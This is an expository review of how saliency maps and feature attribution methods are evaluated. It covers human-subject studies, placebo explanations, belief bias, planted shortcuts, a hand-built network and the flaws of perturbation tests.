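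The table shows how often, in per cent, workers predicted the network's answer in 2021:

| Network and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good network, ordinary passages | 45 | 84 | 79 |
| Good network, misleading sentence added | 38 | 52 | 49 |
| Odd network, ordinary passages | 16 | 58 | 69 |
| Odd network, misleading sentence added | 12 | 63 | 72 |

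On ordinary passages, integrated gradients lead by 5 points for the good network, but plain gradients lead by 11 points for the odd one. A researcher who tested only a good network, as most earlier studies had done, would have recommended integrated gradients.

Matching the good network's answers is weak evidence that people understand the network. Workers who saw integrated gradients gave the true answer 88% of the time, compared with 46% without highlighting. They matched the truth slightly more often than they matched the network, so the highlighting may simply have helped them find the answer in the passage. With the odd network, workers had to give up their own answer to do well. The share of true answers fell from 48% without highlighting to 22% with integrated gradients and 6% with plain gradients.

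Even the result for the odd network is hard to interpret, because workers saw the highlighting on the same passages they were tested on. The attribution scores were for the start and end of the network's answer, so workers could look for the answer among the ten highlighted words. Plain gradients may have marked the answer more clearly without teaching anyone the rule. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in 2020 by withholding explanations during the test. González and colleagues objected that this makes a network's behaviour too hard to learn from the number of examples people can study.

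The groups were also small, with about ten workers for each of the twelve combinations of network, passages and explanation. The significance tests compared average scores per question and didn't account for differences between workers, so a few careless workers could have affected the ranking.

### Choosing the better network

In the second experiment (2021), 48 workers saw the highlighting from two networks side by side and said which network would do better in practice. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Choosing between the good network and the odd one, workers were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, which was not a significant difference. Choosing between the good network and the medium one, they were right 52% of the time with integrated gradients and 85% with plain gradients.

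González and colleagues explain these reversals by belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's validity partly by how believable its conclusion is. For example, if all birds are animals and no animal can fly, then no bird can fly. The argument is just as valid with cats in place of birds, but people reject the version about birds more often because its conclusion is harder to believe. Time pressure strengthens the bias, and online workers have a reason to hurry because they usually earn a fixed sum per task.

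Belief bias makes the odd network easy to reject. Anyone who can answer the question sees that its highlighted words are wrong, so workers only have to pick the highlighting that fits their own reading. They can't use this shortcut to choose between the good and medium networks, because both behave more or less as people expect. In the prediction test, relying on their own reading helps workers predict a good network, whose answers are usually the ones people would give, but misleads them about the odd one.

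This account explains why the second choice was harder, but not why only integrated gradients failed. The workers' comments suggest a possible reason. After workers compared the good and medium networks, about half of their comments on integrated gradients were complaints about irrelevant words, against about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients may still have been the more faithful method. If the networks did use those words, lay people marked down an accurate attribution because it didn't make sense to them.

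Belief bias can also affect how people read a single highlighted word. In a 2022 experiment, Schuff and colleagues coloured the words of short reviews at random. Workers rated words with a strong positive or negative meaning, which matter to a person judging a review, as more important to the model. One worker gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would be important. The effect of meaning did not reappear when the researchers coloured words by their integrated gradients scores instead, so it may be weak or depend on the scores.

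### Ratings, performance and computed scores

The method that performs best can change with the measure, even when the participants and maps stay the same. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in a preregistered experiment with about 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs from one ImageNet category with saliency maps for ResNet-50. They then estimated the network's accuracy on that category and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

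Participants were about equally satisfied with the three methods, at 3.9 to 4.0 out of 5. Their trust in the maps and in the classifier did not differ significantly either. The other results were less uniform. The table shows participants' performance and seven computed scores, with the best value in each row in bold:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
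| Wrong predictions for single photographs | **37%** | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Sparseness (lower is better) | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
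| Energy-based pointing game (higher is better) | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM gave significantly better estimates of accuracy than the other two methods, and fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven computed scores, although it had failed the weight randomisation check in 2018. Having the best result on most of a set of computed scores is therefore not enough to show that a method is faithful.

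The count of four also depends on which scores the researchers included. Insertion and deletion are both perturbation tests, but insertion restores the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred photograph, while deletion blacks them out. Guided backpropagation came last on insertion and first on deletion.

Grad-CAM's advantage with people is modest and may come partly from how the maps were displayed. Participants could see the photograph clearly behind Grad-CAM's heatmaps, only faintly behind LIME's and not at all behind guided backpropagation's. Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph above every map to reduce this difference, but participants in two of the groups still had to match the map to the photograph themselves. Because no group saw photographs without maps, the experiment also can't show whether Grad-CAM helped participants or the other two methods hindered them.

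Participants' opinion of their own understanding was a poor guide to their performance. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. Participants then got more than a third of their yes-or-no predictions wrong.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether maps with better computed scores led to better estimates of accuracy. They found significant associations for 12 of the 21 combinations of score and method, but seven of these were in the wrong direction. For example, participants made worse estimates when LIME's maps scored better on insertion. The energy-based pointing game did best, with an association in the expected direction for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. All of these associations are based on the same 12 categories, so they may partly reflect how hard it was to estimate accuracy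 for each category.

### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Researchers often use a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the one they care about. For example, they might ask people to predict an AI system's decision when they want to know whether its explanations improve people's own decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these two tasks give the same results. The study used a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether the share of fat in a plate of food was above a given level. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

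In a 2020 study, the explanation people preferred changed with the task. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision about the fat content of food. In the decision task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. In the proxy task, 62% of people preferred the AI that showed similar plates, while 63% in the decision task preferred the one that listed ingredients.

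In the decision task, people tended to prefer the explanations based on ingredients, but did worse with them when the AI was wrong. They then answered correctly 48% of the time, compared with 63% with similar plates. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both, at 81% with ingredients and 78% with similar plates. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, because people predicted the AI's decisions correctly 64% of the time with either explanation.

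Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's decision, but they can judge a plate of food without it. Participants in the proxy task found ingredient lists more demanding than similar plates, and those in the decision task may have avoided that effort by accepting the AI's recommendation. The researchers found some support for this when they asked 11 people to think aloud during the decision task. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations.

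The evidence for this account is incomplete. The 11 people were mostly graduate students, who may have had different preferences anyway. The two online tasks also differed in other ways, since people in the proxy task knew the true fat content and earned $2 instead of $5. But the researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal seems reliable for these explanations, though it hasn't been shown for saliency maps. The reversal makes forward simulation a bad way to predict which explanation will help people decide, but not a bad test of whether they understand a model.

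Small changes in experimental design can alter results even when the tasks are realistic. Amarasinghe (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describes a test of three popular explanation methods under conditions close to their intended use. An earlier study also used a real-world setting, but the new design led to "drastically different conclusions" and gave no evidence that the explanations added anything useful.

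### Placebo explanations

People might do better when shown an explanation only because seeing one makes them pay more attention, or because the task has a shortcut that works without it. A placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no information about the model, tests for this.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a placebo test with 796 online workers. The workers compared pairs of models that predict Airbnb listing prices and chose the one they expected to be more accurate on new listings. One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. All the test listings were in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

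For each model, workers saw its prediction and error for one listing, and a bar chart of the features that mattered most. The charts all looked alike, but their numbers came from different places. Some showed the weights of ridge or lasso regression, which are simple linear models. Others came from SHAP, an attribution method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The placebo charts showed random numbers. These are the shares of correct choices in 2020, in per cent:

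| Source of the bar chart | 19 numerical features | Eight more features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Workers shown random charts, the placebo group, were right 60.2% of the time on the larger set of features. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these workers chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, despite instructions not to rely on it. That rule gives the right choice for six of the ten listings in the larger set and five of the ten in the smaller one, which matches the placebo group's scores almost exactly. SHAP's score was 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than the placebo.

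The ranking also changes with the data. Ridge regression came first with 19 features and last, below random numbers, with 27. Part of SHAP's lead may come from the models it explained. With 27 features, those two models had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the test listings, compared with 0.61 and 0.46 for the ridge models, so the better model in SHAP's pair may have been easier to recognise. With 19 features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, which left almost no difference to find.

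Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested saliency maps against placebos. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most of the workers could see a neural network's estimate, and some of these also saw one of three kinds of map. The real maps showed integrated gradients for the network that made the estimate. A second kind came from another network that the researchers had trained to rely on the brightness of the background. The placebo maps highlighted random spots near the edge of the photograph.

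The network's estimate helped, but the maps made no significant difference. In the 2020 experiment, people were wrong by 10.0 years on average without the estimate and by 8.4 years with the estimate alone. When they also saw maps, the average error was 8.0 years with real maps, 8.5 with maps from the other network and 8.7 with random ones. The maps also made no significant difference to how closely people followed the network. The errors are in the order one would expect if real maps help a little, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect of less than a year.

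People gave the three kinds of map similar ratings. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and reasonable, they gave real maps 5.37 out of 7, maps from the other network 5.05 and random maps 4.71. Some participants noticed that the highlighting was on the wall rather than the face, but many accepted the estimate because the age seemed right. Unlike the salient-object maps in the lorikeet study, the random maps avoided the main object, so they are unlikely to have coincidentally highlighted what the network used.

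*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a placebo test with two language models as the judges. They were right 45.0% of the time without explanations, 47.9% with real written explanations and 45.8% with placebos. The differences were not significant, and the result may not apply to people.

### Wording, display and claimed source

Few experiments seem to change only the wording, colour scheme or claimed source of a saliency map. Most of the evidence comes from studies that used another kind of explanation or changed how a map was drawn.

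In 2020, Chu and colleagues showed one group the network's estimates without saliency maps, but under the name Pat, with a picture and a reminder that Pat, like every teammate, isn't perfect. The group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with real saliency maps. A name and a picture don't explain how the network works, so an improvement of this size isn't evidence that people have learned anything from a map.

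Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, varied the display and kept the colour scale fixed. Ninety people judged whether Grad-CAM's maps matched an object in a photograph. A third saw heatmaps, a third contour lines, and a third masks that showed only the pixels above a threshold. In each trial, people saw nine versions of one map, with different thresholds or value ranges, and selected every version that captured the object.

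The choice of display mattered more as the maps fitted the object better. For each rise of 0.1 in intersection over union, people in the 2023 study accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with masks. Heatmaps and contours let people discount weakly highlighted areas, whereas a mask makes every visible area look equally important. A study that shows one method's maps as heatmaps and another's as masks could favour the first because of the display.

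People also accepted more versions of maps that spilled over the object (3.6 of the nine on average) than of maps that covered only part of it (2.4). For maps that spilled over, they preferred higher thresholds, which shrink the visible region. A researcher can therefore increase people's approval of a map by changing the threshold, without changing any of the map's scores.

Schuff and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing highlighted text with bar charts removed the influence of word length on people's ratings, probably because long words no longer received a larger patch of colour. Most of the other distortions remained. Adjusting the colours to offset people's predicted errors stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment but created a new distortion related to word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of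 word length and capital letters using Wikipedia texts, with both random and SHAP scores.

The format of an explanation matters less for some outcomes. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), pictures, rules and sentences all increased people's trust in a system that searches for good settings, but higher trust doesn't show that they understood it better.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians correct advice on chest X-rays and attributed it either to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist. Some X-rays had marks that showed where to look, but these were not a model's saliency maps. For X-rays without marks, attributing the advice to AI roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. Radiologists were also more confident when they thought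 the advice came from an AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale.

The effect on accuracy is uncertain because it was not significant in either group when the researchers analysed radiologists and other physicians separately. All the advice was correct, so anything that made physicians follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. If the advice had been wrong, the same label might have lowered it.

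### Better designs and what they cost

Testing attribution methods on models of varied quality shows whether a method helps only when the model behaves as people expect. It also multiplies the number of participant groups a study needs. González and colleagues paid each worker $5.25, so the 123 workers in their prediction test cost about $650 before fees. Twelve groups of radiologists would cost far more. An odd rule deliberately built into a network is also easier to detect than a subtle fault, so a method that reveals the first may miss the second.

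People have fewer beliefs to rely on when a subject is unfamiliar. González and colleagues mention experiments in which participants considered recipes and medicines for aliens, and the random curves that Baer and colleagues used in 2026 serve the same purpose. But such tasks are less realistic. Radiologists interpret heatmaps using years of knowledge, and an experiment that makes this knowledge useless can't show how they would use heatmaps at work.

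A placebo control needs another group of participants, about 83 people in the study by Chu and colleagues. Researchers also have to choose the placebo carefully, because people can easily dismiss random spots on a wall, while a salient-object map looks convincing but may overlap with what the model used. Including both would show whether a real map does better than an implausible placebo and a plausible one, but would require two extra groups.

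More time and better pay for accuracy may reduce belief bias, but they don't guarantee that maps will help. Chu and colleagues doubled the pay of their best performers and still found no significant benefit from the maps. Realistic tasks cost even more. Buçinca and colleagues accept that requiring them for every new method could slow research, and call for cheaper tests that predict the results of realistic ones.

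Preregistration, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, takes little effort by comparison. It makes it harder for researchers to present a lucky result as the one they expected, but it doesn't fix a poor task or an unequal display. Kares and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that guided backpropagation would do best on both ratings and performance, because they believed that human vision favours edges. They later found the research on edges more divided than they had thought and replaced the prediction with open questions. They disclose the change in a footnote, so readers can see that the results went against the original prediction.

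## What human judgement can show about faithfulness

Placebos, preregistration and fairer tasks make human evaluations more reliable. But some researchers argue that even a flawless evaluation can't test faithfulness, because the participants don't know what the model relied on.

### The argument from plausibility

The argument has four premises:

1. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relied on.
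2. People who rate a map, or mark the region it is supposed to hit, don't know what the model relied on.
3. They go by what they would rely on themselves.
4. Models often rely on other things.

If all four are true, people's approval of a map measures how well it fits human reasoning, which is plausibility.

The second premise is hard to deny for an ordinary neural network. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg drew the strict conclusion from it that tests of faithfulness should use neither people's opinions of explanations nor answers that people marked in advance. Marked answers are also poorly suited to a model's wrong predictions, which need explaining as much as its right ones, because annotators mark the evidence for what the model should have predicted.

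If anything, the third premise overestimates raters, since those in the PASTA project seem to have responded more to a map's overall look than to its overlap with the regions people had marked.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), Ju, Zhang and colleagues tested the fourth premise on four-option reading comprehension questions. They trained a version of BERT that chose the right answer 65.7% of the time. When they deleted the questions and left only the passages and answer options, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

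A person highlighting the evidence for an answer would start from the question. A faithful map for this model might give the question very little weight and so score badly against the person's highlighting. The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them, because it could have used them even if it didn't need them to reach the same answers. But it strongly suggests that the model reached its answers differently than a person would.

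Ju and colleagues give some weight to agreement with people. Most attribution methods compute their scores without human annotation, so a match with what people marked may well come from the model. But it may also come from the image, as it would with an edge detector.

An explanation can improve people's accuracy on a human-AI task without being faithful, even though researchers check participants' answers against facts. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more correct outputs and reject more wrong ones. Team accuracy rises, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's decision.

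Such a system's highlighting would have to carry some information about when the model is right, but the user would learn nothing from it about which words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how plausible explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, apply the argument to the design of attribution methods. People expect a decision with a convincing explanation to be sound, because human decisions with convincing explanations usually are. If developers choose or train a method for plausibility, its maps will look convincing even when the model is wrong. Users will then accept the model's errors, or lose trust in the model if they notice the problem.

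### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people use saliency maps, so usefulness is a goal in its own right. The Siemens workers who found more defects with heatmaps benefited regardless of how accurately the heatmaps described the AI system. Jin and colleagues agree that explanations should help people check decisions, detect biases and discover new knowledge. They also think a good method produces plausible maps when the model is right and implausible ones when it is wrong, so that users can tell the two cases apart.

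Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system has this property even though it highlights at random. Jin and colleagues can exclude such a system only because they also require explanations to be truthful, which they treat as a separate condition that researchers have to test. The argument from usefulness therefore justifies running human-AI tasks, but it doesn't make their results evidence of faithfulness.

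A map informs people only if they understand correctly what the highlighting means. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this point with text classifiers built in two parts. A selector picks some of the words, and a predictor receives only those words and gives the label. The selector could choose a label first and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by picking words near the start of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative". Highlighting the selected words would still seem perfectly faithful, because no other word reaches the predictor.

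Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tested whether such a code was possible by training another network to guess the classifier's decision from only the positions of the selected words. It was right up to 69.1% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and up to 42.4% on news articles with four topics, where chance is 25%. The positions therefore carried some information about the label, though this doesn't show that the predictors used it.

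A person disputing such a classifier's decision might say that it ignored an important sentence, and a developer might conclude that it read the right words but drew the wrong inference. Both would be wrong if the decision had come from the positions. Only a study with people can show how they interpret the highlighting, so this half of the question needs human judgement, even if it can't settle the other half.

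An implausible map can also be useful, because the surprise can prompt people to investigate. In a case from 2019, a heatmap for a network that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than the other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists similar cases in medicine, where surprising heatmaps helped reveal that networks relied on tags or on marks that doctors had made.

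People also tend to reject surprising maps. When Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons to assess heatmaps of brain tumours, the surgeons preferred maps that left out relevant features to maps that included features they considered irrelevant, because the latter were confusing. It is therefore better to examine the model more closely when a map surprises people than to discard the map because they disapprove of it.

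### How much a hit is worth

How much human judgement reveals about a map's faithfulness depends on how well an unfaithful map would do in the same test. Suppose a classifier relies on the main object in 80 of 100 images and on the background in the other 20. People mark the object in every image, and we score two maps in the pointing game. One is perfectly faithful, so it hits the object 80 times. The other, a salient-object map that ignores the classifier, hits it 95 times.

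If we don't know which of the two maps we are looking at, a hit is slightly more likely to come from the unfaithful one. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

hit: 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84

miss: 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

A ratio above 1 favours the faithful map. If both maps seemed equally likely at first, a hit lowers the probability that we have the faithful one from 50% to 46%, and a miss raises it to 80%. The pointing game still ranks the unfaithful map first, because that map scores a hit 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the faithful one.

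People compute saliency maps to find out how often a classifier uses the object, so they don't know that number in advance. If they knew that the classifier used the object in exactly 80 images, they could look for a method that scores 80. The same arithmetic applies to ratings if we count a viewer's approval as a hit.

Now suppose researchers put a small mark in every image and build the classifier so that it has to use the mark. They count a hit if the map's highest point falls on the mark. The faithful map hits it 100 times out of 100, and the salient-object map perhaps 5 times, when the mark is near the middle of the object. A hit favours the faithful map by 1.00 / 0.05 = 20 to 1, which raises the probability that the map is the faithful one from 50% to 95%. A single miss shows that the map isn't perfectly faithful.

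Both cases use the same scoring rule. A hit is strong evidence of faithfulness in the second case because the model is known to use the target, and an unfaithful map would probably miss it.

### Planting the evidence

A mark that matches the label doesn't by itself give researchers a controlled ground truth, because a network may not use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) considers an X-ray dataset in which a watermark indicates cancer. A network that can already recognise cancer from the medical features may disregard the watermark, even if it matches the label perfectly. The researchers therefore first reassign some of the labels, so that the medical features predict them less well, and then add a watermark that predicts the new labels. A network can then reach high accuracy only by using the watermark.

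The correct target can still be easy to misjudge. If positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can classify every image from the top edge alone. A faithful map for a negative image might then highlight the empty top edge, and a test that accepted only the visible watermark would count this as an error.

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text because attribution methods can contradict one another about the same word. For one sentence about a film, a gradient method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, integrated gradients gave it a middling score, and LIME gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

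The researchers took three collections of texts, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and added 20% more examples containing artificial words. They made these examples by inserting the words at random positions in existing texts and setting the label to match, whatever the text said. In the simplest version, a single word such as "#0" or "#1" determined the label. In another, both words were present and the first one determined it.

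Two checks showed that the models used the planted words. In a 2021 test on new texts that all contained the shortcut, models trained with it were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. Nothing else in these texts could have produced the high accuracy. The models trained with the shortcut also remained about as accurate as before on ordinary texts, so they had learned it in addition to the real task.

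The main score is the share of planted words among the k words with the highest attribution scores, where k is the number of words in the shortcut. If the shortcut has two words and only one of them is in the top two, the score is 0.5. In 2021, some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Small technical choices, such as how to combine the gradients for a word into one number, could considerably change a method's performance. Readers couldn't have learned any of this by checking whether the highlighting looked sensible.

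### A network with weights set by hand

Even with artificial data, it can be unclear what a trained network has learned. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test based on the assumption that it used all the relevant objects would have penalised a map for correctly giving no weight to those in the centre.

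They therefore set a network's weights by hand. It receives an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and names the patch colour that covers the most pixels. Its first part detects a colour (R, G, B) at a pixel with the values (r, g, b) by computing

C(r, g, b) = max(0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where each I is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 if they are not. C is therefore 1 only if all three match. The next part adds up the matching pixels for each colour. Every patch pixel matters equally and the background doesn't matter at all, so the researchers know the correct map for any image.

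They scored each attribution map with F1, which here combines the share of the attribution that falls on the right pixels with the share of the right pixels that it covers. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5. These were the main results in 2023:

- Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the background colour, a very dark grey that few people could tell from black.
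- LIME passed or failed depending on which program had divided the image into regions.
- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it.
- Grad-CAM passed as a guide to evidence in favour of a colour, after the researchers had blurred the correct map to allow for Grad-CAM's low resolution.

The result for integrated gradients shows how a method can be sound in principle and still produce an unfaithful map. Nobody knows the right baseline for a photograph, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on some choice of this kind. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Two methods may therefore disagree because they measure slightly different things about the model. A controlled ground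 truth helps only if the experimenter has also decided what the map should measure.

### Mosaics of ordinary photographs

Image mosaics give researchers less control but work with ordinary networks. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) joined four photographs into a square, two from the class they wanted explained and two from other classes. They assumed that most of the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. A method's precision is the share of its positive attribution that falls on those two photographs, so a uniform map scores 0.5.

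The assumption is reasonable for a cat and a sports car but doubtful for a Bernese mountain dog and a Greater Swiss mountain dog, which look alike. As expected, precision in 2024 was much lower for the dogs, but this doesn't mean the maps were worse. The methods' rankings were also more consistent across mosaics when the classes were easy to distinguish. For ResNet-50, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for cats and cars and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole, but for VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6.

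No method did well on all of the study's measures. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a method could get perfect precision by highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph. Rao and colleagues' version of the test processes each photograph separately. This ensures that the evidence lies where the test assumes it does, but it requires changing the network.

### Conspicuous marks and artificial models

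In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found a problem that affects many tests with planted marks. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, the training images had no watermarks.

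The first network clearly used the watermark. Its score for ranking dogs above cats (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Clark and colleagues then compared saliency maps from five methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on the same test images with and without the watermark.

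All five methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those trained on images without watermarks. Whether an image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly a method highlighted the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector. When the researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that bright pixels had low values, the maps highlighted the watermark much less, although the images still contained the same information.

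Some of this highlighting may have been faithful. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may have to detect them in order to discount them and classify the animal underneath. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them, so the watermarks must have affected their outputs. But the maps hardly differed between a network that used the watermark as evidence for a class and one that didn't, so they are little help to someone looking for a shortcut. The heatmap of the horse's watermark might have looked much the same even if the network had not relied on it.

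In the worked example, a hit on the mark favoured the faithful map by 20 to 1 because a salient-object map would nearly always miss. If the unfaithful map instead highlights anything with sharp edges and hits the mark 90 times in 100, the ratio falls to 1.00 / 0.90 = 1.1, and a hit provides almost no evidence of faithfulness. Researchers can strengthen the test by planting two equally conspicuous marks, only one of which predicts the label. An edge-like map would then hit the predictive mark about half the time, so each hit would favour the faithful map by 2 to 1. They can also compare the maps with those from a second network for which the mark is irrelevant, as Clark and colleagues did.

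More generally, built models may not resemble ordinary ones. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-made network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they tested no transformers. Planted words and watermarks are much simpler than the many weak cues that an ordinary network probably combines. A method that finds a planted word may fail to show how a network weighs the tone of a whole review.

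The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. Zhang and colleagues designed their test only to refute the claim that a method is faithful for every network of a given kind. One failure refutes that claim, while a pass shows only that the method worked for the network tested. Even after a failure, the method may still work for the particular classifier someone wants to explain.

### Perturbation tests and their faults

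Perturbation tests avoid this objection because they work on the classifier in question. They also need no human judgement, so Duan and colleagues consider them more objective than expert-grounded evaluation. But their results depend heavily on how the tester removes pixels.

A network may change its output just because it has never seen an image with holes in it. Zhang and colleagues could measure this effect in 2023 because they knew the correct maps for their hand-made network. They compared how F1 and three perturbation tests ranked the attribution methods. For insertion, the rank correlation fell from 0.42 when unfamiliar colours had no effect on the network to 0.02 when they produced unpredictable outputs, as they might in a trained network. For deletion, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

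Retraining the network on altered images solves this problem but creates another, which Rong and colleagues analysed in 2022. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A faithful map highlights the object, which the tester then blanks out. The retrained network can still get every answer right from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and the faithful map gets a bad score.

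Rong and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, x′ is the altered image and M is the shape of the removed region, then

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The test is supposed to measure the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the shape is known. The second term is what the shape reveals by itself. If the tester fills the hole with a flat colour, the network can recover the shape exactly, so the third term, which would otherwise offset the second, is zero.

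The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network that saw only the shapes of the removed regions reached almost 80% accuracy in 2022, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Rong and colleagues filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise, which makes the shape hard to recognise. Before this change, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first produced unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a correlation of −0.01. Afterwards the correlation was 0.61.

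Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both versions of the test still give higher scores to blurry maps. They blurred saliency maps without using the network, so the blurring couldn't add any information about it. With a Gaussian blur, the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with retraining and in 78 of 81 with Rong and colleagues' method. Blurring might make a noisy map more accurate by averaging out the noise, so these figures alone don't prove that the test is at fault. A simpler comparison is stronger evidence of a fault. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels and retraining left the network with 71.0% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Neither choice depended on the network, yet the test would score the rectangle as a far better explanation.

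A researcher can even choose the winner by choosing how to remove features. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods for text in 2021. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how much the output changes. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives. HEDGE scores phrases by blanking out the rest of the sentence. Higher scores are better in every column, and the best is in bold:

| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test blanks out unimportant words |
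|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each attribution method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that a perturbation test is itself an attribution method, so it measures the similarity between two methods instead of faithfulness. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because deleting a word does show what the model outputs without it. But no single way of removing words tests every sense in which a model could have "relied on" them.

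Rankings also change with the network and the images. In their 2024 benchmark, Duan and colleagues tested eight attribution methods and counted two rankings as strongly correlated if the correlation was above 0.8. That held for 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and none of 9 between the two orders of removal. Duan and colleagues also tried filling in the removed pixels as Rong and colleagues recommend, but found no strong correlation in any of four cases. The rankings were stable only across stages of training the same network.

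Duan and colleagues respond by combining the rankings from 26 settings into one. Gradient times input came first and integrated gradients second. Guided Grad-CAM, which online workers had preferred in 2016, came seventh out of eight. Combining many settings should reduce errors that vary between settings, but can't remove an error that all settings share, such as a preference for a certain shape of map.

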